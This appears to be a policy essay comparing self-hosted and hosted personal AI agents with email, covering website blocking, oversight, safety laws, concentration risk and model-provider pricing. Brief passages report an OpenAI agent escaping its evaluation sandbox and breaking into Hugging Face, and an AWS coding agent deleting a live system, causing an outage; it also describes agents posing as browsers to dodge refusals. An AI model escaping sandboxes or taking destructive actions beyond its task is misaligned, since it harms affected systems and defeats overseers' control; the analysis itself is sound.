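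Reports of blocked agents can't show how often websites let in agents hosted at home. Journalists write about Amazon and Meta, not one household's failed purchase, and self-hosters whose agents get through have reason to keep quiet about it. A fair comparison would run the same agent software on the same errands from a home connection and from a rented server, with a person doing the errands by hand as a check. If the home agent succeeded much more often, the network address would be the likely cause. If both agents failed, their behaviour or the site's rules would be a better explanation.

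The planned PACT tokens could widen the gap between home and rented browsers. According to SecurityBrief US, the browser would present the proof that a human is involved, so a local agent that controls its owner's browser might be able to present it too. An agent in a rented browser would need someone else to vouch for it.

These blocks give people a reason to run the agent's browser on a home computer, but not necessarily the rest of the agent. If sites keep refusing traffic from data centres, Meta and OpenAI could move more of the browsing to their customers' computers, where dots can already work, and keep the memory, model and agent software on their own servers.

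## Where agents resemble email and where they differ

Websites screen unfamiliar agents much as mail providers screen unfamiliar servers, but a refusal usually harms an agent's owner less than it harms the owner of a small mail server. The agent's owner can often finish the task another way, and the agent can still do plenty of other tasks. So far, the work of keeping an agent secure is a better reason for households to choose a hosted one than the risk of refusal.

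| Step in the argument | Email | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse is cheap and the receiver pays for it | Holds | Holds, but less strongly |
| Receivers judge the operator | Holds | Holds mainly where visitors do not log in |
| A good reputation costs large operators less per user | Holds | Holds only where sites judge operators |
| Small operators have no remedy | Mostly holds | Mostly fails |
| Users therefore move to large hosts | Partly holds | No good evidence yet |
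| Security is too much work for one person | Plausible | Holds for now |

### The cost of abuse

A spammer pays almost nothing to send one more message, while the receiver pays for filters and storage and loses time. An abusive agent costs more to run if it calls a language model. At a hypothetical one cent per page, visiting a million pages would cost $10,000. But someone who only wants to copy pages or try stolen passwords can avoid that cost by using an ordinary script and giving it an agent's name.

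Websites can also charge for entry, which mail servers generally don't do. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular sites using different software names and compared the responses. When the software used an AI company's name, about 4% of refusals were requests for payment. If such charges became common, abuse would be less profitable.

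### Judging the operator

The same experiment gives the best evidence that websites judge agents by their operator. When software claimed to be ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI program that fetches pages for users, 21.2% of the sites refused it. The figure was 17.7% for Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent, and only 0.5% for the Firefox browser.

The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher, which runs from an address Anthropic has published, to request 180 pages that had blocked their imitation. It retrieved 77% of them. Most of these sites had apparently blocked the imitation because it could not prove it was the fetcher it claimed to be, much as a mail server might treat a message that fails authentication as suspicious.

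Many of these websites were stricter with well-known names than with unfamiliar ones, whereas mail providers tend to distrust senders they don't know. Only 5.7% of the websites refused a research bot with an invented name. The passenger's agent might therefore get further under its own name than under a well-known one it can't prove is its own.

That advantage depends on which company screens the site's visitors. Among sites behind Akamai, a large rival of Cloudflare, 32% refused the unknown bot, compared with 0.9% behind Cloudflare. The two companies served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. A self-hosted agent can therefore face the same two companies' rules on many unrelated websites, just as a small mail server repeatedly faces Google's and Microsoft's filters.

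The experiment covered only public pages. Email often arrives unsolicited from strangers, whereas an agent often works inside its user's own account, so a shop can judge the account instead of the operator.

Banks worry that agents can do more damage when they have access to an account. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, has warned that customers who give agents their passwords may be liable for what the agents do, according to InternetUA. eBay also forbids unauthorised agents from buying on a user's behalf.

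The law on agents that act inside users' accounts is unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the order Amazon won in March against Perplexity's shopping agent, but the main case continues. In *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Manic (2026) explains that Amazon relied on its conditions of use when it blocked Meta's Muse in September. Muse had no name of its own that Amazon could list in robots.txt, the file that lists the pages bots should avoid, and Amazon could no longer rely on the federal computer fraud law.

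### Other people's conduct

Wherever websites judge agents by their operator, a large agent host has the same cost advantage as a large mail provider. But its many unrelated users also share one source, so honest users can be penalised for what others do, much as small mail servers are penalised for what their neighbours do.

Cloudflare says its best response to a known attack is often to block everything from the same source, which could cut off every user of an agent platform. Suppose one user in 10,000 is abusive. A host with a million users would have about 100 abusers, while a household's agent would have a 99.99% chance of having none. But a website can't tell that the household is honest, and it may have a long record of the host's behavior.

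Large mail providers have abusive users too, but few receivers can realistically block all mail from Gmail. A website can more easily block all traffic from Muse while agents bring in only a small share of its orders. If that share grows, a host's size will better protect it from being blocked.

Websites need a way to limit each user separately, because a limit on the whole host's traffic doesn't solve the problem. Rescorla and Barnes point out that a service may have many subscribers but only a few who visit a given site. A limit high enough for all the subscribers would let one abuser send far too many requests.

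The planned PACT tokens could give websites such control over individual people, which email authentication does not give receivers. Under the design in Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), an agent can either present its owner's credential, in which case the owner stays accountable for the agent's conduct, or have its operator vouch for it.

A site would not learn who had vouched for a visitor, so it would have to give every agent with an accepted endorsement the same starting allowance, whether the agent belonged to a household or a Meta customer. Each agent's allowance would then rise or fall with its conduct. If several sites used the same service to manage allowances, good conduct on one would improve access to the others, and the passenger would not need decades of visits to one airline to build a record.

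Websites can't use Cloudflare's PACT system yet. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet*, the system is meant for cases where a person is involved, and it does not address agents acting on their own. An agent that rebooks a flight while its owner sleeps might not qualify unless sites let it use the owner's credential unattended.

### What a refused user can do

Small mail operators used to have more ways to contest being blocked. According to Gamba and colleagues, the volunteer-run blocklists had removal procedures, whereas the large providers' filters don't tell senders why a message failed, and the main industry group for deliverability restricts its membership. The locksmith may not even learn that an invoice went to spam.

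When a website refuses an agent, the agent's owner usually finds out and can do the task by hand. They may also be able to use an agent in their own browser. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) checked the sites of 555 merchants with two kinds of software that identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither kind could read the home page. Among the 35 travel sites, the figure was 43%.

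The researchers also examined four large merchants more closely. Three refused the automated visitors at their offer pages, but an AI assistant in a browser on a person's own device could read all three sites. Some refusals are therefore easy to work around. However, the person was present and approved each step, so this doesn't show how the sites would treat an agent working alone.

An agent can also avoid refusals by leaving out its name. In Chen and colleagues' tests from a home connection, 69% of the refusals that software received under AI names disappeared when the same software claimed to be Chrome. Many agents already do this, according to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect them. Leaving out the name helps self-hosters only while that detection remains unreliable.

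Large operators do not always have a better remedy, as Meta found at Amazon. InternetUA reports that bot checks also stopped Meta's assistant, Muse, at Walmart, even though the two companies have an agreement. Walmart says it did not design the checks to block Muse. Until it changes them, Muse's users have to wait or place their orders themselves.

### The customer behind the agent

A mail provider loses little when it wrongly refuses the locksmith's invoice. A shop that refuses an honest agent may lose a sale. Suppose a share q of agent orders is abusive, each honest order earns the shop m dollars, and each abusive one costs it L dollars. The shop gains from admitting agents if

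(1 − q)m > qL, or q < m / (m + L).

If m is $5 and L is $100 (both invented figures), the shop should admit agents as long as fewer than about 4.8% of their orders are abusive. A mail provider earns almost nothing from accepting one more stranger's message, so for email m is close to zero and even a small risk can justify refusing the message.

The shop's threshold falls if refused customers come back and order by hand. If four out of five do, the shop gains only $1 on average by admitting an honest agent, and the threshold falls to about 1%. A shop whose customers rarely go elsewhere therefore loses less by blocking agents than one with close competitors. Neely adds that businesses don't want an intermediary to keep customer data and take part of the profit, which gives them a reason to refuse even honest agents.

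### How many sites an agent needs

A mail server is of little use if the main providers reject its messages, because its owner can't choose which providers customers use. But an agent can do a lot with one mailbox, a calendar and a folder of files, and its owner can stop sending it to sites that block it.

Studies of how people use agents offer some support for this difference. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), people use OpenAI's Codex to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication as well as to write code. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a finding that programming accounts for 58% of the text that models process for developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Much of this work needs few outside websites. But developers and office workers are a poor guide to how households use agents, and Meta and OpenAI advertise their personal agents for shopping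 and travel.

Less popular websites also appear easier for agents to access. Outside the 10,000 most popular domains, Chen and colleagues found that between 7.8% and 10.9% of sites refused AI companies' on-demand fetchers by name. An agent that mostly deals with local businesses may be refused less often than one that shops at the largest stores.

No published study shows users giving up self-hosted agents because websites refused them. Self-hosting of email has clearly declined, but partly because of office software and upkeep.

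### Security work

OpenClaw's open control pages and frequent fixes show why an owner might want someone else to run an agent. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) adds some evidence about the servers that give agents access to outside tools. Of 56 such servers on the hosting platform Smithery, 53 required authentication, and none let strangers list their tools. Of 20 hosted elsewhere, only ten required authentication, and seven let anyone list their tools.

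According to the study, careful operators may be more likely to choose Smithery, so the platform may not deserve all the credit. The sample is also small and contains no personal agents. Still, the pattern matches OpenClaw's record, in which safer defaults could have prevented much of the exposure.

The work of keeping a server secure is a plausible reason to move both email and agents to a centralized host. But an agent's owner has more to lose than a mail server's owner, because an intruder may be able to use every account the agent can open.

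### What refusals cost in time

Suppose an agent handles 200 tasks a month, and its owner loses five minutes each time a website refuses it. If websites refuse a self-hosted agent on 10% of tasks and a hosted one on 4%, self-hosting costs

200 × (0.10 − 0.04) × 5 = 60 extra minutes a month.

An owner who also spends two hours a month on updates and repairs would lose three hours in total compared with using a hosted agent. If the refusal rates were reversed, self-hosting would save an hour on refusals, but with two hours of upkeep the owner would still lose an hour overall. Self-hosting would save time only if upkeep took less than an hour a month.

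These rates are illustrative but realistic. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that 7% to 15% of 10,000 websites blocked automated browsers, depending on how the researchers configured them. The 4% rate is close to a rough estimate from Chen and colleagues' data. If 17.7% of sites refuse requests that claim to be Claude-User without proof, and the real fetcher fails on 23% of pages from those sites, about 4% remain out of reach. That 4% includes pages the fetcher declined to open.

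The reversed rates are also plausible, since an agent at home may be mistaken for its owner more easily than one in a data centre. Either gap would be smaller for an agent that mostly sorts files. If only 50 of the 200 tasks involved outside websites, the difference would fall to 15 minutes, and upkeep would matter far more than refusals.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases can be. Five minutes may be enough to reorder printer paper, but a passenger whose agent fails to rebook a flight overnight could lose the last seat.

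### When agents would follow email

If most websites demanded proof of identity from automated visitors and accepted it only from a short list of operators, their refusals would push personal agents towards large hosts. Websites would also have to get better at detecting agents that posed as ordinary browsers, because otherwise self-hosters could ignore the list. Cloudflare and Akamai could make this happen quickly, because a change in their default rules would affect about half of the popular sites in Chen and colleagues' sample.

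The pressure would grow if banks and shops required operators to cover losses, which few households could afford, and if shopping and travel became the main uses of personal agents. Households would also have good reason to move to a hosted service if self-hosted software kept needing hours of attention each month, even without more refusals.

### When they would not

Agents would be less likely to follow email toward centralized hosting if websites judged each user separately and households could easily get the necessary credentials. Ordinary accounts could partly meet these conditions. Cloudflare expects that some sites will require an account before showing any content if current defences stop working. People would lose privacy, but a site could then judge a self-hosted agent by its owner's account.

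Competition could help too, since a shop that refused agents would lose more sales if customers readily switched to shops that admitted theirs. Self-hosted software would also need to update itself reliably and start with safe settings, because equal access to websites would not help an owner who had no time to keep the agent secure.

People could also use different hosts for different tasks. A household might run an agent at home for its files and mail, where refusals by outside services hardly matter, and use a hosted agent for airlines and shops that accept only operators they know.

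## What concentrated hosting does to oversight

A few large hosts would make it easier to find and stop a misbehaving agent. They would also make rare failures far more damaging, because one break-in or outage could affect most personal agents at once. The main American safety laws apply only to companies that train very large models, which limits regulators' power over hosts.

### What a host can see and stop

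Suppose a faulty agent sends a locksmith 400 requests for quotes in one night. If Meta runs the agent, its staff can look up what happened, pause the agent, warn its owner and check whether other customers' agents have the same fault. They can then fix the software for everyone. If the agent runs on a stranger's laptop, the locksmith may have only an email address to trace it by.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues analysed these advantages in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), before most personal agents existed. They examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They started with "deployers", which includes both companies that run agents and companies that serve models to users. Because deployers already handle an agent's inputs and outputs, they can introduce all three measures themselves.

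Real-time monitoring checks each action and does not need to keep a record, much as a messaging service can delete a harmful message without saving the chat. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit. Logs help with harm that people notice only later, such as bias in a hiring agent that shows up after hundreds of decisions. A company that hosts many agents can also spot problems that are not visible in any one agent's behavior. For example, thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at the same time could overload a bank, even though it may be fine for one agent to do so.

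Later papers call for more detailed records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action and handover and giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, so investigators can tell which of several identical copies took an action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents can record their own work automatically. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached a decision, so a log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why.

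OpenClaw running at home could keep an equally detailed log, but its owner could delete the log, and an investigator would have to find the owner first. Hosts don't always keep good records either. Chan and colleagues note that some companies offered business customers a service without logging, and that Google's version deleted its records after 72 hours, so they would be gone by the time a locksmith complained a week later.

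### Tracing an agent that runs at home

A self-hosted agent is easier to trace than it looks, because it usually calls a remote model. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the evidence is split between two parties. The locksmith has the agent's messages, while the model provider has the account behind them, and neither can match one to the other. The researchers propose a way to connect them:

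1. An authorised body, such as the abuse team at the locksmith's mail provider, puts an unusual reference code in a reply to the agent.
2. The agent software passes the reply to the model.
3. The abuse team gives model providers the code and the approximate time.
4. The provider that finds the code in its logs identifies the account, and can then warn or suspend its holder.

A dishonest owner could remove the code by having software reword incoming messages. Chocron and colleagues therefore also hide signals in the meaning of a message, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. Software that strips out that meaning also removes information the agent needs for its task. In their tests, plain codes traced agents almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide, and the hidden signals still worked despite attempts to remove them.

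The method depends on model providers keeping logs and answering honestly. It also doesn't work for agents whose models run entirely on the owner's machine. But it would let a regulator trace many home agents through a few model providers, even if hosting never became concentrated.

A large operator can also be hard to trace. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. OpenAI had the records all along, but Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic that it should ask OpenAI for them.

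### Whom the safety laws reach

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No household will reach that threshold. A home graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second (an assumed speed) would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years.

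New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. The text published by the New York State Senate counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning towards the threshold, but the developer must have used the full amount itself. A host that made small changes to a downloaded model would therefore probably remain outside the law.

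Illinois also regulates whoever trains the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth would bring more developers under the three laws, but the laws still wouldn't cover companies that only host agents.

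The EU AI Act applies more broadly. Under the definitions that accompany its *Article 2*, a company can be the "provider" of an AI system if it offers the system under its own name, even if another company developed it and it is free. A host that trains no models could therefore have duties in Europe, though these depend on how the law classifies its agent. It is harder to say whether a company that only rents out a machine for OpenClaw is a provider, because the customer installs and runs the agent.

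| Law | Person with an agent at home | Host that trains no models | Company that trains a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Outside | Outside | Must report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Outside | Outside | Must report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside | Outside | Must report within 72 hours; large developers also need yearly audits from 2028 |
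| EU AI Act | Exempt for purely personal use | Can count as provider of the agent | Can count as provider of both model and agent |

The European exemption for personal use would cover a passenger who uses an agent to rebook a holiday flight, but not a locksmith who uses one to send invoices, because that is professional work. Open-source systems have a separate exemption, which excludes high-risk systems, among others. The European Commission has called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

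Even for Meta and OpenAI, the American laws cover few of the things likely to go wrong with a personal agent. In California, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. If a thief broke into a host and stole $900 from each of a million users, the $900 million loss would fall below the $1 billion threshold. Even a larger theft would count as a catastrophe only if a frontier model had done something on the law's list, such as stealing without meaningful human supervision.

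The Hugging Face break-in may also fall outside the definition, since Chocron and colleagues mention no injury or loss on that scale. But California also counts some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so whether the break-in qualifies could depend on how the agent escaped. In Europe, the AI Act exempts testing before a product's release but not testing in real-world conditions. An evaluation that was meant to stay in a sandbox but reached another company's servers does not clearly fit either category.

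The reporting deadlines also allow long delays. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery. A company that noticed a problem three months late could still report it on time. All three states have a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life, but it also depends on the company knowing about the danger.

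### One large failure or many small ones

Suppose 100 hosts each run 10,000 agents, and each host has a 2% chance of a break-in in any year. On average, break-ins expose 20,000 of the million agents a year. A single host running all million agents with the same 2% chance has the same average, but it exposes no agents in most years and all of them in about one year in 50.

If agents are split equally among n hosts, and each host independently has a probability p of a break-in each year, the expected share of exposed agents is p for any n. The standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 2%, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points with one host and 1.4 with a hundred. With a hundred hosts, the chance that at least ten are broken into in the same year is about 1 in 29,000.

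| Arrangement | Average share exposed per year | Chance of any exposure | Chance of total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent hosts, 2% each | 2% | 87% | Practically zero |
| One host, 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One better-protected host, 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 hosts, 2% each, plus a 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all | 3% | 87% | 1% |

If the single host's better security cuts its risk to 0.2%, the average loss falls tenfold, to 2,000 agents a year, but the host still has about a 2% chance of exposing everyone within ten years. People who care mainly about the average loss should prefer this host, while a government worried about a million mailboxes being stolen at once might reasonably prefer the hundred smaller hosts.

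The 0.2% may also be hard to achieve, because a bigger host is a more valuable target. If each agent's data were worth $10 to a thief, breaking into the single host would bring in $10 million, compared with $100,000 for one of the smaller hosts, so attackers could afford to spend much more on breaking into it.

Having many hosts doesn't guarantee safety. If they all run the same software, one flaw can expose them all, as in the table's fourth row, where the chance of total exposure is five times that of the better-protected single host. Self-hosted agents have the same weakness. The one-click OpenClaw flaw affected owners everywhere, although an attacker still had to get each owner to click a malicious link.

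Email security has failed under both central hosting and self-hosting. A breach at Yahoo exposed at least 500 million accounts, according to a university article on research by Liu and colleagues. The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange hit tens of thousands of organisations that ran the same software on their own servers.

The article also lists global outages of Gmail and Google Drive in August and December 2020, and an Outlook outage in October 2021. Email tolerates outages fairly well because a sending server that gets no response normally tries again later. An agent outage could do more harm. If a storm cancelled hundreds of flights while the main host was down, the host's customers would have to rebook by hand, and some would be asleep. When service returned, all the agents could try to rebook on the same airline sites at once.

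Professional operators can also cause outages with their own agents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours.

Regulators could get most of the benefits without a single dominant host. If 50 hosts of equal size each kept logs, named a contact and suspended abusive users, an official could still quickly reach whoever ran a faulty agent, and a break-in at one host would expose 2% of agents. The hosts would need different software, or at least separate systems, to avoid failing together. They would also be slower than a single host to spot an attack spread thinly across all 50, unless they shared warnings.

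### Surveillance and government orders

An agent's log can reveal most of its owner's life, including messages, purchases and travel plans. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than people because the agents' activity passes through a central company. Governments or the company could abuse that access.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can already compel American providers to hand over stored data such as email, even if it is abroad and belongs to a foreigner. An order for an agent's records could reveal much more than an order for a mailbox, since the agent may hold passwords and a record of everything it did on other sites.

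Concentrated hosting would also make it easier for a government to switch agents off. China's restrictions on OpenClaw had to reach many separate organisations, whereas a government could send one order to a dominant host. This power would be useful during a dangerous malfunction, but a government could also use it against journalists or political opponents.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting what officials can see. A regulator could normally receive totals or records without names, and ask for one person's log only with a compelling reason and, if necessary, an independent adjudicator's approval. They cite the American commodities regulator, which collects identifying information only about traders whose trading exceeds a certain volume.

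Encryption would protect owners better but make some oversight harder. If Meta's planned encrypted version of Muse works as described, Meta could not search the stored logs for signs of abuse or hand over readable copies. A program inside the machine might still block dangerous actions, but comparing agents across users would be difficult.

### Relying on the host's own account

A host that holds all the records largely controls what others learn about a failure. California exempts critical incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York will send its first yearly summary to state leaders in 2028. Developers may also redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. Some of this secrecy is justified, but a Muse user might never learn that a reported incident involved Muse.

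Some outside checks exist. California and New York let members of the public report critical incidents, but people can report only the incidents they know about. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers from tying auditors' pay to their findings. But the auditors check compliance with rules on catastrophic risk and would not necessarily examine how a host protects its users' passwords.

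Outsiders can inspect self-hosted software more easily than software that runs on a company's servers. Outside researchers have found many flaws in OpenClaw's public code, and an outsider found the file-theft flaw in Claude Cowork, which runs on customers' computers. Researchers can test Muse and dots as users, but they can't examine the companies' servers without permission.

Bollinger and colleagues want monitors that do not depend on the AI companies for money or information. After interviewing 14 experts, they recommend collecting conversations that users have shared publicly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already used this method to document hundreds of incidents. They admit the most revealing evidence, such as internal logs, often belongs to the companies. Independent monitors could therefore catch some omissions in a host's account but would still need the host's help to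 establish what happened.

### Oversight at other points

Regulators do not have to rely on hosts alone, because several other companies can observe or stop part of what an agent does.

| Company | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Nearly all of the agent's activity | The whole agent | Agents hosted elsewhere |
| Model provider | Text sent to and from its model | Access to the model | Actions outside the model; agents with a local model |
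| Website | Requests to that site | Access to the site | Activity elsewhere |
| Bank or payment firm | Payments and account activity | A payment or account | Harm that involves no money |
| Cloud company | Use of its machines | The rented machine | Agents on home computers |

Model providers can monitor more self-hosted agents than anyone else. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the most reliable detection point available is traffic to the companies that run advanced models, because a small number of cloud providers handle that traffic. No one has yet tested their method on a confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control.

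Attackers with their own infrastructure often depend on these companies too. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a lone attacker who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. In the second case, neither model provider would have had the complete record.

Relying on a few model providers brings back some of the dangers of relying on a few hosts, including surveillance and a single target for government orders. But model providers see less than hosts do, and an owner can usually switch to another model without moving the whole agent.

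Websites can act against an agent wherever it runs, and tools such as the Hashed User ID let them block one account instead of a whole host, but they may not notice an agent that imitates a person. Banks and payment firms have an advantage because many must already check their customers' identities. They can hold a suspicious payment until the owner confirms it, but they can't stop the 400 requests for quotes, which involve no payment.

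Chan and colleagues propose that websites and financial firms refuse agents without approved identifiers. They recognise that this could push people towards certified hosts, including ones that log far too much, so a rule meant to oversee home agents could move them into a few data centres. A free and automatic certification service would reduce that pressure. Chan and colleagues compare it to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites.

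They also suggest limiting the requirement to high-risk services, or considering good practice when deciding an owner's legal liability. Under the second approach, the owner of the faulty agent could keep running it at home and would have a reason to keep logs and use an identifier before anything went wrong.

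## What concentrated hosting does to market power

A company can have market power over personal agents without hosting any of them. An agent needs a model, a browser or phone to work through, websites that allow it access, and a way to pay. A company that controls one of these can refuse service, raise the price or favour its own product. In the clearest cases so far, which involve Anthropic's models, Meta's WhatsApp and Google's Android, the power did not come from hosting other people's agents.

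### Who can refuse, charge or favour

| Company | What it can refuse | What it can charge for | What it can favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Access to its models | Each request, or a monthly plan | Its own agent software |
| Agent host | Service to a user, or an add-on | Running the agent | Shops and apps it has deals with |
| Browser or phone maker | Control of apps, voice activation | Access or certification, where the law allows | Its built-in assistant |
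| Web security firm | Entry to the sites it screens | Payments between agents and sites | Agents on its own list or platform |
| Payment network | A purchase | A share of each payment | Agents it has approved |
| Large platform | Access to accounts, messages or data | The same access | Its own assistant |

These powers matter more when the user has no alternative. An OpenClaw user can choose among several model providers, but probably owns one phone and cannot choose which company screens the airline's visitors. Mozilla AI, which sells tools for switching between models, argues in *The Future of AI is Personal* that an agent will be personal because of the systems it can reach, such as Google's or Microsoft's office software. If so, the owners of those systems have more leverage than a host that only runs the agent. Google would have more than most, since it also supplies models and controls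 Android and Chrome.

### Anthropic's change to Claude subscriptions

On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their monthly plans to power OpenClaw, and said the rule would soon cover other outside agent software. Subscribers could still use the models through OpenClaw if they paid by the amount of text processed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the plans "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Cherny added that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was putting customers of its own products and its paid developer service first.

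The cost argument is easy to follow, because a flat price works only while light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose 99 out of 100 subscribers on a $20 plan each cost $8 a month to serve, and the other runs an agent all day at a cost of $1,500 (all invented figures). The average cost per subscriber is

(99 × 8 + 1,500) / 100 ≈ $23.

A single heavy user in a hundred has turned a profitable plan into a loss.

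Published estimates of the real gap vary a lot. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude in a day on a $200-a-month plan. It also reports that heavy users were paying a little under a fifth of the metered price. The daily figure must describe extreme use, since even $1,000 a day for a month would be 150 times the price of the plan. Metered prices include whatever profit Anthropic makes, so they overstate its costs.

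Some users reported bills 10 to 50 times higher than before. To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage. *OpenClaw Is Dead*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, puts the new cost of a personal OpenClaw agent at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month. That agent wrote code and summarised large archives, so a household that only wanted help with email and flights would pay much less.

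Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed software and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change Anthropic's mind but, by their account, got only a week's delay. The complaint has some merit, because Claude Code can also run long tasks and remained covered by the plans.

The Next Web also notes that the change came within weeks of Steinberger's move to OpenAI. But according to a Chinese report, iFeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), Anthropic disabled several outside tools through a server change before it tightened its written terms in mid-February, so the dispute probably began before Steinberger changed jobs. Anthropic may well have had both cost and competition in mind. Its cost argument would be stronger if it published its costs for a typical hour of OpenClaw and of Claude Code.

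### OpenAI's opposite policy and Anthropic's reversals

On May 2 Sam Altman announced that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there, according to Claw Times. The Next Web thinks OpenAI was trying to win customers, while Anthropic was trying to protect its margins. Manifest, a software company, points out that OpenAI's public statements on the subject are not contracts. OpenAI has since launched its own hosted agent, dots, which gives it more reason to reconsider allowing this use. In late November, OpenClaw's instructions still listed OpenAI among the companies whose subscriptions work with the software.

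Anthropic partly reversed its policy in May, but outside agents would draw on a separate monthly credit, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Zed, whose code editor was affected, puts the credit at $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, with metered prices after that. Forrester's analyst would have used up the largest credit in four to eight days. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that subscribers reacted angrily and some said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex.

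Anthropic withdrew the credit on June 15, the day it was due to start. According to iFeng, it had been in effect for about two hours. Anthropic confirmed in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that outside apps would continue to draw from subscribers' ordinary limits.

Anthropic's position now depends on how the agent signs in. OpenClaw's setup page, *Anthropic*, describes how OpenClaw can pass requests through Anthropic's own Claude Code program on the same machine. That use counts towards the ordinary plan. ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) reported as early as April 21 that Anthropic's staff had approved it.

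A tool that logs in to Claude directly may get different treatment. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes trying this in July with a coding agent called Pi and receiving a warning that Anthropic would bill the use separately. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending requests through their users' plans, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

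Since October, Anthropic has also given subscribers on some larger plans a monthly allowance of metered use. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for Max subscribers and nothing for Pro. Most of the April restriction therefore no longer applies to OpenClaw users who follow the approved route. But OpenClaw warns its users that Anthropic can change the arrangement at any time, and the past year suggests they should take that warning seriously.

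This pressure on self-hosted agents came from their model supplier, not from concerns about abuse, prompt injection or reputation. Anthropic gave cost and capacity as its reasons, and no website refused the agents. Email has no real equivalent, because the locksmith's mail server does not depend on a supplier that also sells a rival mail server. The change also made Anthropic's own agent software much cheaper to use than OpenClaw with the same model. Users who switched became more dependent on one company, but they did not necessarily move to a hosted agent, because Anthropic's software includes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which run on the customer's computer.

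### Whether open-weight models reduce the dependence

After the price change, Forrester's analyst kept using OpenClaw but sent its everyday requests through the marketplace OpenRouter to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run. This cut the cost by a factor of about 20, to perhaps $1.25 to $2.50 a day. The analyst kept a Claude subscription for serious coding.

The analyst had first considered running a model at home, but the best graphics card in the house had 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at a compressed four bits each, takes up

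10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes.

Just holding the model would take 21 such cards. Apple's desktop computers with 256 gigabytes of memory had a wait of about five months, and Apple had stopped selling the 512-gigabyte version. Smaller models fit on an ordinary card but can do less. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest because it sells the chips, expects agents to run locally by default and send only some requests to larger remote models.

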